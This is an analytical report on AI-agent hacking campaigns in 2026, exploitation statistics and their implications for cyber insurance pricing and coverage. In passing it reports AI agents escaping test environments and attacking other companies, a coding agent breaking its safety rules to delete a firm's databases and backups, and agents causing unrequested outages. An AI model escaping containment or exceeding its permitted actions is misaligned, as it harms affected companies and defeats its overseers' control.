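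The increase also seems to have come late in the year. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. If the November figure uses the same definition, VulnCheck added 868 in the next four and a half months, or nearly 200 a month. Garrity had called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", but warned it was too early to tell whether exploitation would catch up with discovery. The later count suggests that exploitation was starting to catch up. But part of the rise could come from better detection or reporting, since a flaw enters the catalogue when someone notices an attack.

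Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, does not calculate the share of published flaws that are exploited, because the published total is affected by how flaws are registered. More organisations can now issue the official identifiers for flaws, which accounts for part of the total's growth. On this view, the fall in the exploited share is partly an artefact, and the count of exploited flaws is the number to track.

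Other researchers have found the same gap between discovery and exploitation. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, used the US government's shorter list of exploited flaws. Greig (2026) gives Google's figures in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record.

| Count | Periods compared | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
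|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, from Garrity | First half of 2026 against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Talos, from Hinton | 2026 against a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google, from Greig | First eight months of 2026 against all of 2025 for exploited flaws | Monthly total doubled between January and August | Up 11%, from 127 to 141 |
| VulnCheck, from Cornelißen and VulnCheck | 2026 to mid-November against all of 2025 | Roughly doubled | Up 54%, from 884 to 1,363 |

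The rows are not directly comparable because each organisation defines exploitation differently, but in all four, exploitation rose more slowly than discovery. Microsoft's October 2026 update is an extreme example. By Talos's count, it covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had already used one of them. "Disclosure does not equal weaponization," Talos's researchers wrote. They expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code.

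Flaws found with AI don't seem to be especially dangerous either. Garrity identified 1,061 of them, and attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. A VulnCheck researcher argued in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) that, for now, AI helps people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. Most of the 14 exploited flaws probably had a fix, so the risk again depends on whether owners install fixes in time.

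### The shrinking time to fix a known fault

The argument from basic security is weakest when attackers exploit a flaw before organisations install the fix. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that exploited flaws have become the most common way into breached organisations, accounting for 31% of breaches in Verizon's annual study. Over the same period, the median time to install a fix rose from 32 days to 43.

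Attackers have been getting faster. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Rapid7, another security company, reported that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). It also found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The figures differ so much partly because VulnCheck's median includes flaws of every severity, some of which attackers first exploited long after publication. An owner who needs 43 days is in time for many flaws, but far too late for the serious ones that attackers want most.

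In November 2026 VulnCheck put deliberately vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records program, on the internet to see who would attack them. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five newly published flaws within 24 hours, and that the test machines recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. None of the program's flaws appeared on the US government's list of exploited flaws, so a clinic that waited for the list would have had no warning. Baines's main findings show how little time a careful owner may have against any automated attacker, but they don't attribute the attacks to AI agents.

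In Garrity's count for the first half of 2026, 23% of exploited flaws already showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day they were published. That was down from 29% in 2025, and the drop does not look like the result of AI agents finding large numbers of undisclosed flaws.

### What the campaign's failures show

In the October campaign, AI agents tried to break into about 1,200 websites, and about 1,100 of them, or roughly 92%, had no reported breach. The simplest reading is that most of the shops were secure enough to withstand a day of such attempts.

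But the agents could have failed for other reasons. Some projects may have been unfinished when Reuters took its count, because a typical success needed about 23 hours and the operator was still adding targets. Others may have stopped when a model refused a request or a server failed. If half of the 1,200 attempts were incomplete, the agents would have breached about 100 of the remaining 600 sites, or 17%, and the failure rate would still be 83%. Finishing the incomplete attempts couldn't plausibly have turned most of the failures into successes, but 92% is too high an estimate of the share of sites that can resist.

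Success rates also vary between campaigns. The September spree that Gambit documented involved 105 attack projects and led to breaches at 25 companies, according to Claims Journal, a rate of about 24%. The targets and tools differed, but the shops' defences alone are unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

Repeating the attack would help show whether the sites that held out were well defended or lucky. If the attacks failed mostly by chance, each new round would breach about 8% of the remaining sites, and about 35% of the original list would have been breached after five rounds. If sound defences stopped them, later rounds would breach almost no more sites until someone published a new flaw. At NorForge's estimate of about $5 per project, another round against 1,100 sites would cost only $5,500, so an attacker may well try it.

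The 8% breach rate is also less reassuring than it looks. An insurer whose customers normally have a 2% chance of a loss in a year would be alarmed if 8% of them suffered one in three weeks. But a breached website does not necessarily cause a loss. By the companies' own accounts, SharkNinja's support site and the vendor's site in Cummins's case were both peripheral. Companies often protect their main systems better than their minor ones, so these breaches fit the view that agents find what owners have neglected. They are poor evidence about the other victims, though, because a business such as an online retailer depends on its website for sales in a way that a large manufacturer does not.

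### Where the two views part

The day before the campaign began, Marius Sandbu, an AI specialist at the consultancy Sopra Steria, urged Norwegian businesses to stay calm and keep giving priority to basic security. In *KI-agentene kommer* (Sandbu, 2026), he described current agents as often noisy and not very strategic, which makes them easier to detect. He thought the greatest short-term threat was probably competent attackers using AI to do more, and that businesses would notice a wave of security updates before they noticed fully autonomous attacks. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, warned against judging risk by the number of flaws fixed, since some are easier to exploit than others.

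Rapid7's figures partly support this calm view. Townsend reports that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents the firm tracked in the third quarter. The true share is probably higher, because a victim's logs may not show whether a person or an agent entered a command.

Sandbu wrote before the October breaches, but they confirm part of what he expected, since the hacker was competent and AI multiplied what one person could do. The breaches fit less well with his description of agents as unstrategic, because in one case the agents got into a large company through a less obvious flaw, which Fagerland took as a sign of real skill. Sandbu himself described an OpenAI test from the summer in which agents, running with reduced safeguards, discovered an unknown flaw and broke out of their isolated environment. Agents can therefore go beyond published flaws, and the disagreement is about how often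 criminals' agents do so and against whom.

Google's researchers mostly blame familiar faults. They attribute the rise in exploitation during 2026 to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, not to "a flood of new zero-days". AI speeds this up because an attacker can have a model compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, then attack those still running the old version. If most AI-assisted attacks work this way, an organisation that installs fixes promptly avoids most of them.

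Fagerland's case suggests that agents may also breach organisations that have fixed every known fault, but it doesn't settle the matter. The flaw was in a control panel open to the public internet, and someone who stresses basic security could argue that the company should never have exposed it. Reuters also does not say whether the flaw was already known or had a fix.

The large counts of exploited flaws also can't show whether familiar weaknesses still determine who is breached. They cover flaws with an official identifier, which are mostly in products that many organisations use. A mistake in one shop's own code or server setup usually has no identifier, so it isn't counted. An agent could find such a mistake by studying a single site for 23 hours, and the company couldn't fix it by installing updates. Even if agents are getting better at finding these mistakes, VulnCheck's 1.4% would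 not change.

The open Cairn panels may already provide better evidence, because they showed which weaknesses the agents had found at each target. For every successful break-in, a researcher could check whether the fault was publicly known, whether a fix existed and how long the owner had had to install it. If nearly all the breached companies had left old faults open, underwriters could keep identifying risky customers by checking for such faults. If many had not, customers who pass today's checks are riskier than their premiums reflect. A large group might fall between these two cases, having installed the fix within the usual 43 days but a month too late to prevent the break-in.

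## Whether cyber insurance should cost more

Insurers can check customers for old faults to help decide whom to accept, but they must still decide what to charge. Some people in the industry expect cheap attacks to make claims more frequent and think prices should rise as a result. Others think competition, retentions and better security justify current prices. Most spoke before the campaign became public on 19 October 2026. Those who have spoken since were discussing AI attacks in general, and none seems to have published a price calculation based on the campaign.

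### Who holds each view

The clearest argument for charging more came in July from William Altman, director of cyber threat intelligence services at CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers. He is quoted in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026). Altman argued that ransomware gangs used to need a paid team, and that this expense limited how many victims were worth attacking. If an agent can run a whole attack for almost nothing, small and medium-sized businesses "become viable targets at scale". He wanted insurers to re-examine pricing models that assume attackers must be selective, but he called the evidence "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses".

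The rating agency Moody's was also worried before October. Recamara (2026), in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*, adds that cyber losses were gradually spreading to property and casualty policies whose prices had never accounted for them. Others doubted the price for reasons that had little to do with AI. In February, Insurance Times quoted Carlo Ramadoro, head of cyber and technology at the broker Lockton, who thought pricing was "nearing the lower end of sustainability" because claims from earlier years were reducing profits. His warning is somewhat credible because brokers negotiate for buyers, although their commissions usually rise with premiums.

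On 16 November, after the campaign, the specialist cyber insurer Coalition warned that AI could raise both claims and premiums (Underhill, 2026, *Coalition*). It was concerned about financial fraud and business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked or imitated email account to trick a company into paying them. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) opens with a similar case, in which an employee is on a video call with someone who appears to be the chief executive of the parent company. Such frauds could make claims more frequent even if no agent ever broke into another website, so an increase in "AI claims" would not by itself confirm Altman's argument.

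On the other side, PropertyCasualty360's *the state of the cyber insurance market in 2025* (2025) reports that executives at Liberty Mutual and Resilience linked lower rates to customers' better security and to ample capacity (the amount of insurance that companies are willing to sell). In July 2026, S&P Global found insurers and brokers who thought that prices still covered the risk. Since the campaign, Yoshinari Endo, a managing executive officer at the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, has come closest to defending current prices. *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (Sano, 2026) reported on 20 November that he expected cyber losses to stay within the company's annual plan despite a surge in claims. But he was talking about one year's profit, and an insurer can stay within its plan in a bad year even if its prices would be too low were every year that bad.

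S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, which uses data up to July 2026, explains how insurers stayed profitable while threats grew and prices fell. Insurers stopped covering unprofitable groups of customers or charged them more, kept good customers, and insisted on strong security. Customers also detected attacks sooner and recovered better, which limited the size of losses.

Only part of this supports the current price. Better security can justify a lower premium because it lowers the expected payment. Competition explains why a premium is low but doesn't show that it is high enough. Retentions protect insurers from small losses only if insurers keep them high, and in a soft market customers can bargain them down. The broker Marsh found that commercial insurance buyers were generally getting lower deductibles, a form of retention, in the third quarter of 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *Global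 Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*), though this may not hold for every cyber policy.

### Where prices stood in autumn 2026

Claims Journal's story on the campaign linked to its article *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026), which reports that cyber rates had fallen for four years in a row. The article summarises a briefing by the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body. It could not have taken the campaign into account, because Claims Journal's sister publication, Insurance Journal, first ran it on 16 October. A rate is the price of a given amount of cover, so total premiums can grow while rates fall if more businesses buy policies or existing customers buy more cover.

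Brokers' figures cover different customers and periods but broadly agree. Lockton's *Carriers showing more discipline even as competition continues* describes rates as close to a floor.

| Market and period | Change in cyber rates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, 2025 | Down 13% | Claims Journal |
| Overall, 2026 to October | Down about 5% | Claims Journal |
| Lockton's data, first quarter of 2026 | Median down 0.5% | Lockton |
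| United Kingdom, mid-2026 | Down 7% on average | S&P Global |
| Worldwide, third quarter of 2026 | Down 4% | Hemenway |
| United States, third quarter of 2026 | Flat | Hemenway |

Together, the falls in the first two rows would reduce a $10,000 premium at the end of 2024 to about $8,270, and it would then have to rise by 21% to return to the old price. The falls also varied widely between customers. In Britain, rates fell by 12% for mid-sized businesses and 19% for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion. Serena France-Hayhurst, Marsh's UK cyber placement leader, told S&P Global that "it really is a bit of a bloodbath".

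Cyber insurance prices fell worldwide in the third quarter, for the thirteenth quarter in a row, but in the United States they had stopped falling. The quarter ended five days after the hacker started and almost three weeks before anyone reported the campaign. Lockton had already expected rates to be flat or rise by up to 5% in the second quarter. If prices rise in early 2027, the campaign may have had little to do with it, because the decline was already ending.

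Insurers' margins determine how much they can pay in extra claims at current prices. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) summarised figures from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators in the United States. The loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes on claims, rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. An insurer loses money on underwriting when its combined ratio, the total of claims and expenses as a share of premiums, passes 100%.

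Suppose expenses take 35 cents of each premium dollar. With 53 cents going on claims, the insurer keeps 12 cents, and the cost of claims could rise by 23% before it made an underwriting loss. If it cut its prices by 5% while claims and expenses stayed the same, it would keep 7 cents on the same cover, and the cost of claims could rise by only 13% before it made a loss.

The reported ratio may also be too low. Some claims, especially privacy lawsuits, take years to settle, and insurers have to estimate their cost in the meantime. Hemenway (2026), in *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*, reported in June that the rating agency AM Best saw signs of eventual "adverse development", which means old claims turn out to cost more than insurers set aside. Lockton's *Cyber Insurance Market Update* likewise found that claims from 2023 and 2024 were getting materially worse. In May, a market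 specialist named Cheshire warned in Insurance Business' *Cyber insurers question whether the soft market is sustainable* that "our loss ratios may be higher than we actually think they are." If 2025's claims ultimately cost 15% more than insurers had estimated, the loss ratio would be about 61%, and more than half of the margin in the example above would disappear.

S&P Global Ratings described two possible paths for cyber insurance prices. In one, insurers raise rates gradually and combined ratios stay below 100%. In the other, they keep underpricing for another year or two, lose money, and then raise premiums sharply and sell less cover, as they did after the surge in ransomware around 2021. The agency thought the gradual path more likely because US rates were already falling more slowly. By its reasoning, customers may gain little from another year of cuts if a sudden increase follows.

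### Who buys cyber insurance

Altman's argument is mostly about smaller businesses, few of which have cyber insurance. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimates that only 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized businesses have it, according to the October article in Claims Journal. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, puts the worldwide figure at about 10%. In Japan, one of the four countries the hacker targeted, a 2025 industry survey cited by Sano put the figure at 8.8%.

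An increase in attacks on small businesses would therefore cause many uninsured losses. It would still matter to insurers, because small customers already make most claims. Coalition's chief revenue officer, Shawn Ram, told PropertyCasualty360 that organisations with revenues under $25 million accounted for 64% of cyber claims in 2024. The hacker's typical target had at least 200,000 visits, so the victims may also be more likely to be insured than the average small business.

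Few businesses buy cyber insurance, and higher premiums could put off those that insurers most want to reach. Claims Journal suggests, however, that cost may not be the main obstacle, because businesses often misunderstand what cyber insurance offers. Take-up has also stayed low despite four years of falling rates. News of attacks may do more to attract buyers than another discount. At Sompo, another large Japanese insurer, inquiries about increasing or widening cover had tripled by November, according to Sano.

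Forecasts of total premiums also allow for this demand. The October article cites Swiss Re's projection of $16.4 billion worldwide in 2026 and $17.1 billion in 2027, an increase of about 4%. The data company GlobalData expects premiums to grow 10% in 2027, to $18.3 billion, as businesses respond to more frequent attacks, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026), published a month later. Neither forecast shows how much of the growth would come from higher prices, so the gap between them does not measure AI's effect on rates.

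### What the claims data show

In the United States, claims rose 20% in 2025, to 56,323, which Sano cites as part of a worldwide rise. The number of policies rose faster, by 33% to 5.84 million, so claims per 1,000 policies fell from roughly 10.7 to 9.6. An existing customer's risk could still have stayed the same or even risen, because many of the new policies may be small ones that rarely produce a claim. The total number of claims therefore doesn't show whether prices should rise.

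An insurer's expected payments can rise even when its customers make fewer claims. The insurer Chubb found that claim frequency among large US businesses fell 34% in 2025, while the average claim more than doubled, to over $4.4 million. Together, these changes raised the expected payment per customer by at least 32% (0.66 × 2 = 1.32).

Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. If incidents happened independently at May's rate, a two-week count would usually vary by about seven either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. But incidents may not be independent, because one faulty supplier can affect many clients at once. The count may also have risen because Marsh had more clients, or because news of AI attacks led companies to look harder for incidents and report them sooner.

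Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, told Reuters that "we could attribute AI to a significant number of these", but gave no figure. She blamed the speed and scale at which attackers had adopted AI tools, and the longer time companies were taking to contain and respond to attacks.

Insurers in Japan saw an even larger increase. Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of claim notices in October, and Sompo's claims were 2.5 times their average for the year to September. The hacker attacked Japanese shops, but so did other people using other AI tools that autumn. Neither insurer said how many of its claims involved AI or came from this campaign, and some of the notices will not lead to a payment.

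If notices tripled in one month and were normal in the other eleven, the year's total would rise by only 17%, which fits Endo's expectation that losses would stay within the plan. If notices stayed at triple the normal level for six months, the year's total would double. The November and December figures will therefore be a better guide to the right price than October's.

No published claims data for 2026 appear to count AI-driven attacks separately. The closest figures come from crime reports, which include uninsured victims, and from one security firm's own cases. The FBI recorded nearly $893 million of losses associated with AI-driven incidents in 2025, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in cyber losses reported to it that year. Rapid7 found that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. An underwriter could not use either percentage as a surcharge, because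 some of the criminals would have attacked without AI.

### What an attack costs the hacker

Spread over 1,200 attempts, the campaign's $5,000 token cost comes to about $4 each. With 100 successes, about 8% of the attempts succeeded, or one in 12, at $50 apiece:

$5,000 ÷ 1,200 attempts ≈ $4.17 per attempt

$4.17 × 12 attempts per success ≈ $50 per breach

NorForge's own assumptions were slightly different but gave the same result.

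The $50 doesn't include the hacker's time or the cost of hosting the control panels, which Snorre Fagerland traced mainly to one network, run by Cgi Global Limited. The hacker would also have to do more work to turn access into money, and perhaps give a share to the people who sell stolen cards. But a hacker who uses stolen AI keys may pay nothing for tokens.

As an invented example, if the servers cost $700 and the hacker spent 80 hours on the campaign at $40 an hour, 100 breaches would cost $3,900, or $39 each. Even several times that amount would be small compared with what a successful theft of payment data might bring in.

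The figures also show how Altman's argument works. An attack is worth trying if the average gain from a success exceeds the cost of the attempts needed to get one. Suppose a human team costs $2,000 per attempt and also succeeds once in 12 attempts. It would ignore any business worth less than $24,000 to a thief. At $4 per attempt, the threshold drops to about $50, so businesses worth between $50 and $24,000 also become possible targets, although counting the hacker's own time would raise the lower figure.

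This helps forecast claim frequency, for which none of the experts gave numbers. One campaign of this size would barely change the national figures even if every victim had insurance and filed a claim, because a hundred claims are less than 0.2% of the 56,323 that US insurers reported for 2025. Raising the national total by 10% would take 5,632 more claims, or about 56 such campaigns. An operator who kept up the October pace could run about 17 a year, so three or four operators could run 56 in a year, spending about $280,000 on tokens in total.

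That calculation assumes that every victim is an insured American business with a loss above its retention. If only 15% of victims had insurance, it would take about 375 campaigns and 22 operators working all year, but the token bill would still be under $2 million. The hackers might also run out of easy targets, and customers might improve their defences. The number of willing criminals and vulnerable sites is now more likely to limit claim frequency than the cost of AI is.

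### What the breaches would cost an insurer

An insurer's costs depend on what happens after the break-in. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies and normally pays 200 claims a year, averaging $100,000 each after retentions. It pays $20 million a year, or $2,000 per policy. This hypothetical group is riskier than the US average, with about twice as many claims per policy.

Now suppose AI agents breach another 100 of its customers. The table keeps the cost of the original 200 claims the same at every retention level to isolate the effect of the new breaches.

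| Loss from each of the 100 breaches | Retention | Insurer's extra cost | Cost per policy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $1 million | $2,100 | 5% |
| $20,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $2,000 | 0% |
| $20,000 in 90 cases, $200,000 in 10 | $10,000 | $2.8 million | $2,280 | 14% |
| $20,000 in 90 cases, $200,000 in 10 | $25,000 | $1.75 million | $2,175 | 9% |
| $200,000 | $10,000 | $19 million | $3,900 | 95% |
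| $200,000 | $25,000 | $17.5 million | $3,750 | 88% |

With a $10,000 retention, the number of claims rises by half in every case, from 200 to 300, but the insurer's cost rises by between 5% and 95%. A forecast that AI will raise claim frequency by 50% is therefore of little use for pricing unless it includes the size of the new claims.

If the insurer raises the retention to $25,000, customers bear all $2 million of the small losses instead of half. The higher retention makes little difference for losses of $200,000. An insurer that responds to AI attacks by raising retentions can keep its premiums the same, but each customer gets less coverage for the same money.

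The table leaves out the cost of the attack because that cost doesn't affect these figures. If each breach had cost the hacker $500 instead of $50, the insurer would pay the same for the hundred breaches. An attack's cost helps predict how many attacks there will be. For the breaches that have already happened, the extent of data theft is unknown and matters far more, since a theft could move a case from the first row of the table to the fifth.

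A few serious thefts are enough to change the result. With a $10,000 retention, 17 losses of $200,000 among the 100 breaches would raise the insurer's cost by about 20%. In the September campaign that Gambit documented, the stolen card records came from two of at least 27 breached companies. At that rate, about seven of every 100 breaches would be serious thefts, and the insurer's cost would rise by about 11%. The real increase could be higher, because losing hundreds of thousands of card records may cost a company much more than $200,000.

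Business interruption can have a similar effect. IOA, an insurance agency, cites a 2025 NetDiligence study of claims from businesses with less than $2 billion in revenue, which found that incidents that interrupted business cost 650% more on average than those that did not. At that ratio, a $20,000 incident would become a $150,000 one. An online shop that must close while specialists clean its payment page could suffer such a loss even if the intruder took nothing. Payouts are also very uneven, as Lockton found that a small share of ransomware notifications produced about three-quarters of them.

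Better security could reduce these losses too. Claims Journal cites IBM's finding that breaches cost an average of $4 million at organisations that use AI and automation in their security, and $5.93 million at those that do not. The average is about a third lower, but organisations that buy such tools may also have larger security teams and better backups. Insurers can reasonably give a discount for good security without assuming that one product accounts for the whole difference. In September, underwriters were already asking for documented proof of security improvements, according to *Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions* (Rosanes, 2026).

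On this evidence, insurers have good reason to stop cutting rates and some reason to charge more at the next renewal. Plausible assumptions can easily raise the expected payment by 5% to 15%, and at a 60% loss ratio the 14% rise in the table would add about $470 to a premium of $3,330. The expected payment would nearly double only if most breaches became serious losses, which nobody has shown. Raising every customer's premium would be a blunt response, because a shop that takes card payments has much more to lose than a company whose website holds only product manuals.

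### Separate break-ins and a shared flaw

All these calculations treat breaches as separate events. Accumulation risk, the risk that a single cause leads to many claims at once, has to be calculated differently. Two days after the campaign became public, an emergency involving PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, illustrated this risk.

On 21 October, PHP's developers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The emergency became known as PHP2Shell. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily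 limited access to their sites.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of the feared mass exploitation by 26 October. In *Cyberrisikoen er høy. Hva gjør du nå?*, Rydland (2026) wrote on 10 November that attackers had exploited a critical PHP flaw within days, apparently referring to the same emergency. The article confirms that the first attacks came quickly but doesn't show how many sites they reached.

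In the October campaign, a breach at one shop gave the agents no automatic way into the next. When many sites share a flaw, attackers do the difficult work once and can then use the same method on every site that has not installed the fix. If that cut the time per site from the campaign's typical 23 hours to one hour, the 2,300 hours the agents spent on their hundred successful breaches would be enough for 2,300 breaches.

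Suppose 7,000 of the same invented insurer's 10,000 customers use PHP, and attackers breach 5% of them before they install the fix. The insurer then receives 350 claims within a few days. If each claim costs it $190,000, as in the table's fifth row, the total is $66.5 million, more than three times what it normally pays in a year. If each costs $10,000, the total is $3.5 million, which the insurer can absorb. The extent of the damage again makes a large difference, but in the bad case the insurer has no time to raise prices between claims.

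Separate break-ins give insurers more warning than mass exploitation of a single flaw, because claims build up over months and insurers can raise premiums as policies come up for renewal. Insurers can also limit their losses by covering different kinds of business, since a hacker who wants card numbers from online shops has little interest in a law firm. A flaw in PHP, however, would affect both. An October without mass exploitation helps that year's profit, but it doesn't show that insurers can stop charging for accumulation risk, the risk that one event will cause many claims at once.

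No insurer or modelling company seems to have published a loss estimate for the PHP flaws. For a sense of scale, estimates of insured losses from a Microsoft outage ranged from $100 million to $700 million, according to a Claims Journal headline of 17 November. That is between 0.6% and 4.2% of GlobalData's figure for worldwide cyber premiums in 2026. Insurers would lose as much from about 530 to 3,700 separate breaches at $190,000 each. An outage causes different losses from a theft, so these figures can't be used as an estimate for the PHP flaws. Their sevenfold range also suggests how hard such losses are to estimate, even after the event.

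Reinsurers bear much of this risk, and S&P Global Ratings describes cyber as one of the most heavily reinsured kinds of insurance. Most of this reinsurance is quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of both premiums and claims. Reinsurers also increasingly sell cover that pays only when claims from one event or a whole year exceed an agreed amount. Some insurers pass extreme risks to investors through catastrophe bonds, such as Hannover Re's $35 million bond for major cloud outages, but investors have shown little interest in covering frequent smaller losses. Losses from frequent agent break-ins would therefore fall mainly on insurers and their quota-share reinsurers, who would need to recover the cost through ordinary premiums.

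Insurers have also been adding to their accumulation risk. To compete, some now cover more of the business a customer loses when an attack hits one of its suppliers. S&P Global Ratings warns that this links customers whose losses would otherwise be separate. An agent that breaches one widely used supplier could cause claims from many businesses it never attacked.

Separate break-ins can also become linked because victims need the same specialists to recover. Satter (2026), in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, reports that Guy Segal of the Israeli security company Sygnia realised the company had reached its limit when a client in Asia reported a breach on 29 October. A shop that waits a week for investigators may stay closed a week longer, and its insurer may have to pay for the lost sales. A hundred small break-ins could therefore cost much more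 when every response firm is busy than in a quiet month. An insurer that estimates the size of claims from quiet months would charge too little, even if it predicted the number of attacks correctly.

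## Whether existing policies would pay

A typical cyber policy would cover the October 2026 break-ins, because these policies usually cover losses from unauthorised access. The hacker had no permission to enter, and it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI agent typed the commands. A company whose own AI agent destroys its data has a weaker claim, since there may have been no unauthorised access. Articles about AI and insurance often discuss the two kinds of loss together, which can make cover for ordinary hacking look more doubtful than it is.

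### Losses with and without an attacker

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's live databases and backups in nine seconds. Nobody had attacked the company. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, explains that the agent broke its safety rules using a genuine access key with too many permissions. Insurers generally write cyber policies with an intruder in mind, so a company in this position might have no event that triggers coverage.

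Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives a harder example, in which a company lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses. The agent instead exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company authorised the agent's entry but not these actions. Policies commonly cover data theft by an employee with a valid login, and the company could argue that its agent is comparable. The insurer could reply that the agent is the company's own software, and that faulty software is not a security breach. Some cyber policies also cover "system failure", an unplanned outage with no attacker, but this cover may pay only for lost sales and repairs.

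The AI developers' own accidents fall between these cases and ordinary hacking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies without direct human instruction. For the companies attacked, an outsider's software got in without permission, so a trigger based only on access fits. A trigger that requires a malicious act might not, because nobody intended the attack. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, argues that the distinction between malicious and accidental acts does not hold for AI, because an incident is a breach whether someone instructed the agent or its safeguards failed, as Hinton (2026) reports in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*.

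Criminals' AI agents can also cause damage that their users did not intend. Hinton cites a case that Gambit Security documented in June, in which an AI system helping with an intrusion at an Australian energy utility knocked a firewall offline. The attacker wanted access and had not asked for an outage. The utility's policy would probably still have been triggered, because the outage resulted from a break-in.

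| What caused the loss | Example | Does unauthorised access fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal directing AI agents | The October campaign | Yes |
| A criminal's agent causing damage nobody ordered | The Australian utility | Probably, because of the intrusion |
| A developer's test agent attacking another company | The OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents | Yes, unless the policy requires malice |
| A company's own agent going beyond its task | Claims Journal's example | Open to dispute |
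| A company's own agent using a valid key | PocketOS | Perhaps not |

### What insurers changed before the campaign

The developers' escaped agents prompted the August article in Claims Journal, for which Reuters interviewed analysts and eight executives. The article reported that insurers were reviewing their policies, mostly to clarify how existing language applies to AI and less often to exclude it. The hacker did not begin until 25 September, so none of these changes was a response to the October campaign.

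Ryan Kratz, head of cyber in North America at the insurer MSIG USA, said that insurers would have to keep reviewing their policy language as AI became able to find and exploit weaknesses autonomously. The survey reports no specific new clause from MSIG.

QBE, an Australian insurer, was improving protection for some new AI exposures. Its global head of cyber, Serene Davis, said that if an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident, the losses would stay within the cyber policy. "AI is treated as a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk," she said. Under that approach, the October break-ins would be ordinary cyber claims.

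Beazley, a British insurer, told Reuters that companies wanted broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that it was developing new cover. Three weeks later it launched a "clarifying endorsement", an amendment that expressly includes AI-related events in its existing cyber cover. Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) attributes the change to the spread of AI through systems that cyber policies already cover, not to a particular incident. The article appeared on 18 September, a week before the hacker started.

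These endorsements are replacing "silent AI", insurers' term for cover that exists only because a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. The law firm Fenwick thinks the period of silent AI is ending, with some insurers confirming cover and others narrowing it. Coalition also sells an endorsement that affirms AI cover. Insurance Business' *Coalition boosts cyber policies with affirmative AI endorsement* says it is available with Coalition's Canadian policies and some American ones.

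According to Salangsang, the typical endorsement confirms that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure. It may also confirm that a deepfake can trigger cover for fraudulent payments. This would help a company such as Arup, which lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. The endorsement adds little for a shop that AI agents hacked, because the shop could already show unauthorised access. It may not help PocketOS either, because it doesn't settle whether a company's own agent, using a valid key, has caused a security failure.

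### The dispute over exclusions

Insurers have two main reasons to exclude some AI losses. They have few past claims to base prices on, and they fear that one fault could affect many customers at once. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's error. If those claims averaged $1 million, they would total $10 billion, or about 61% of the $16.4 billion in worldwide cyber premiums that Swiss Re projects for 2026.

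An insurer that regards AI as an old risk in a new form may still worry about how much it could have to pay. In April 2026, Jonathan Hopkins of the law firm DAC Beachcroft told a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that existing kinds of claim could become more frequent and more severe. His presentation, *AI and Policy Wordings*, also raised new causes of loss, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data used to train a model. An absolute exclusion for AI was one of the options on the agenda.

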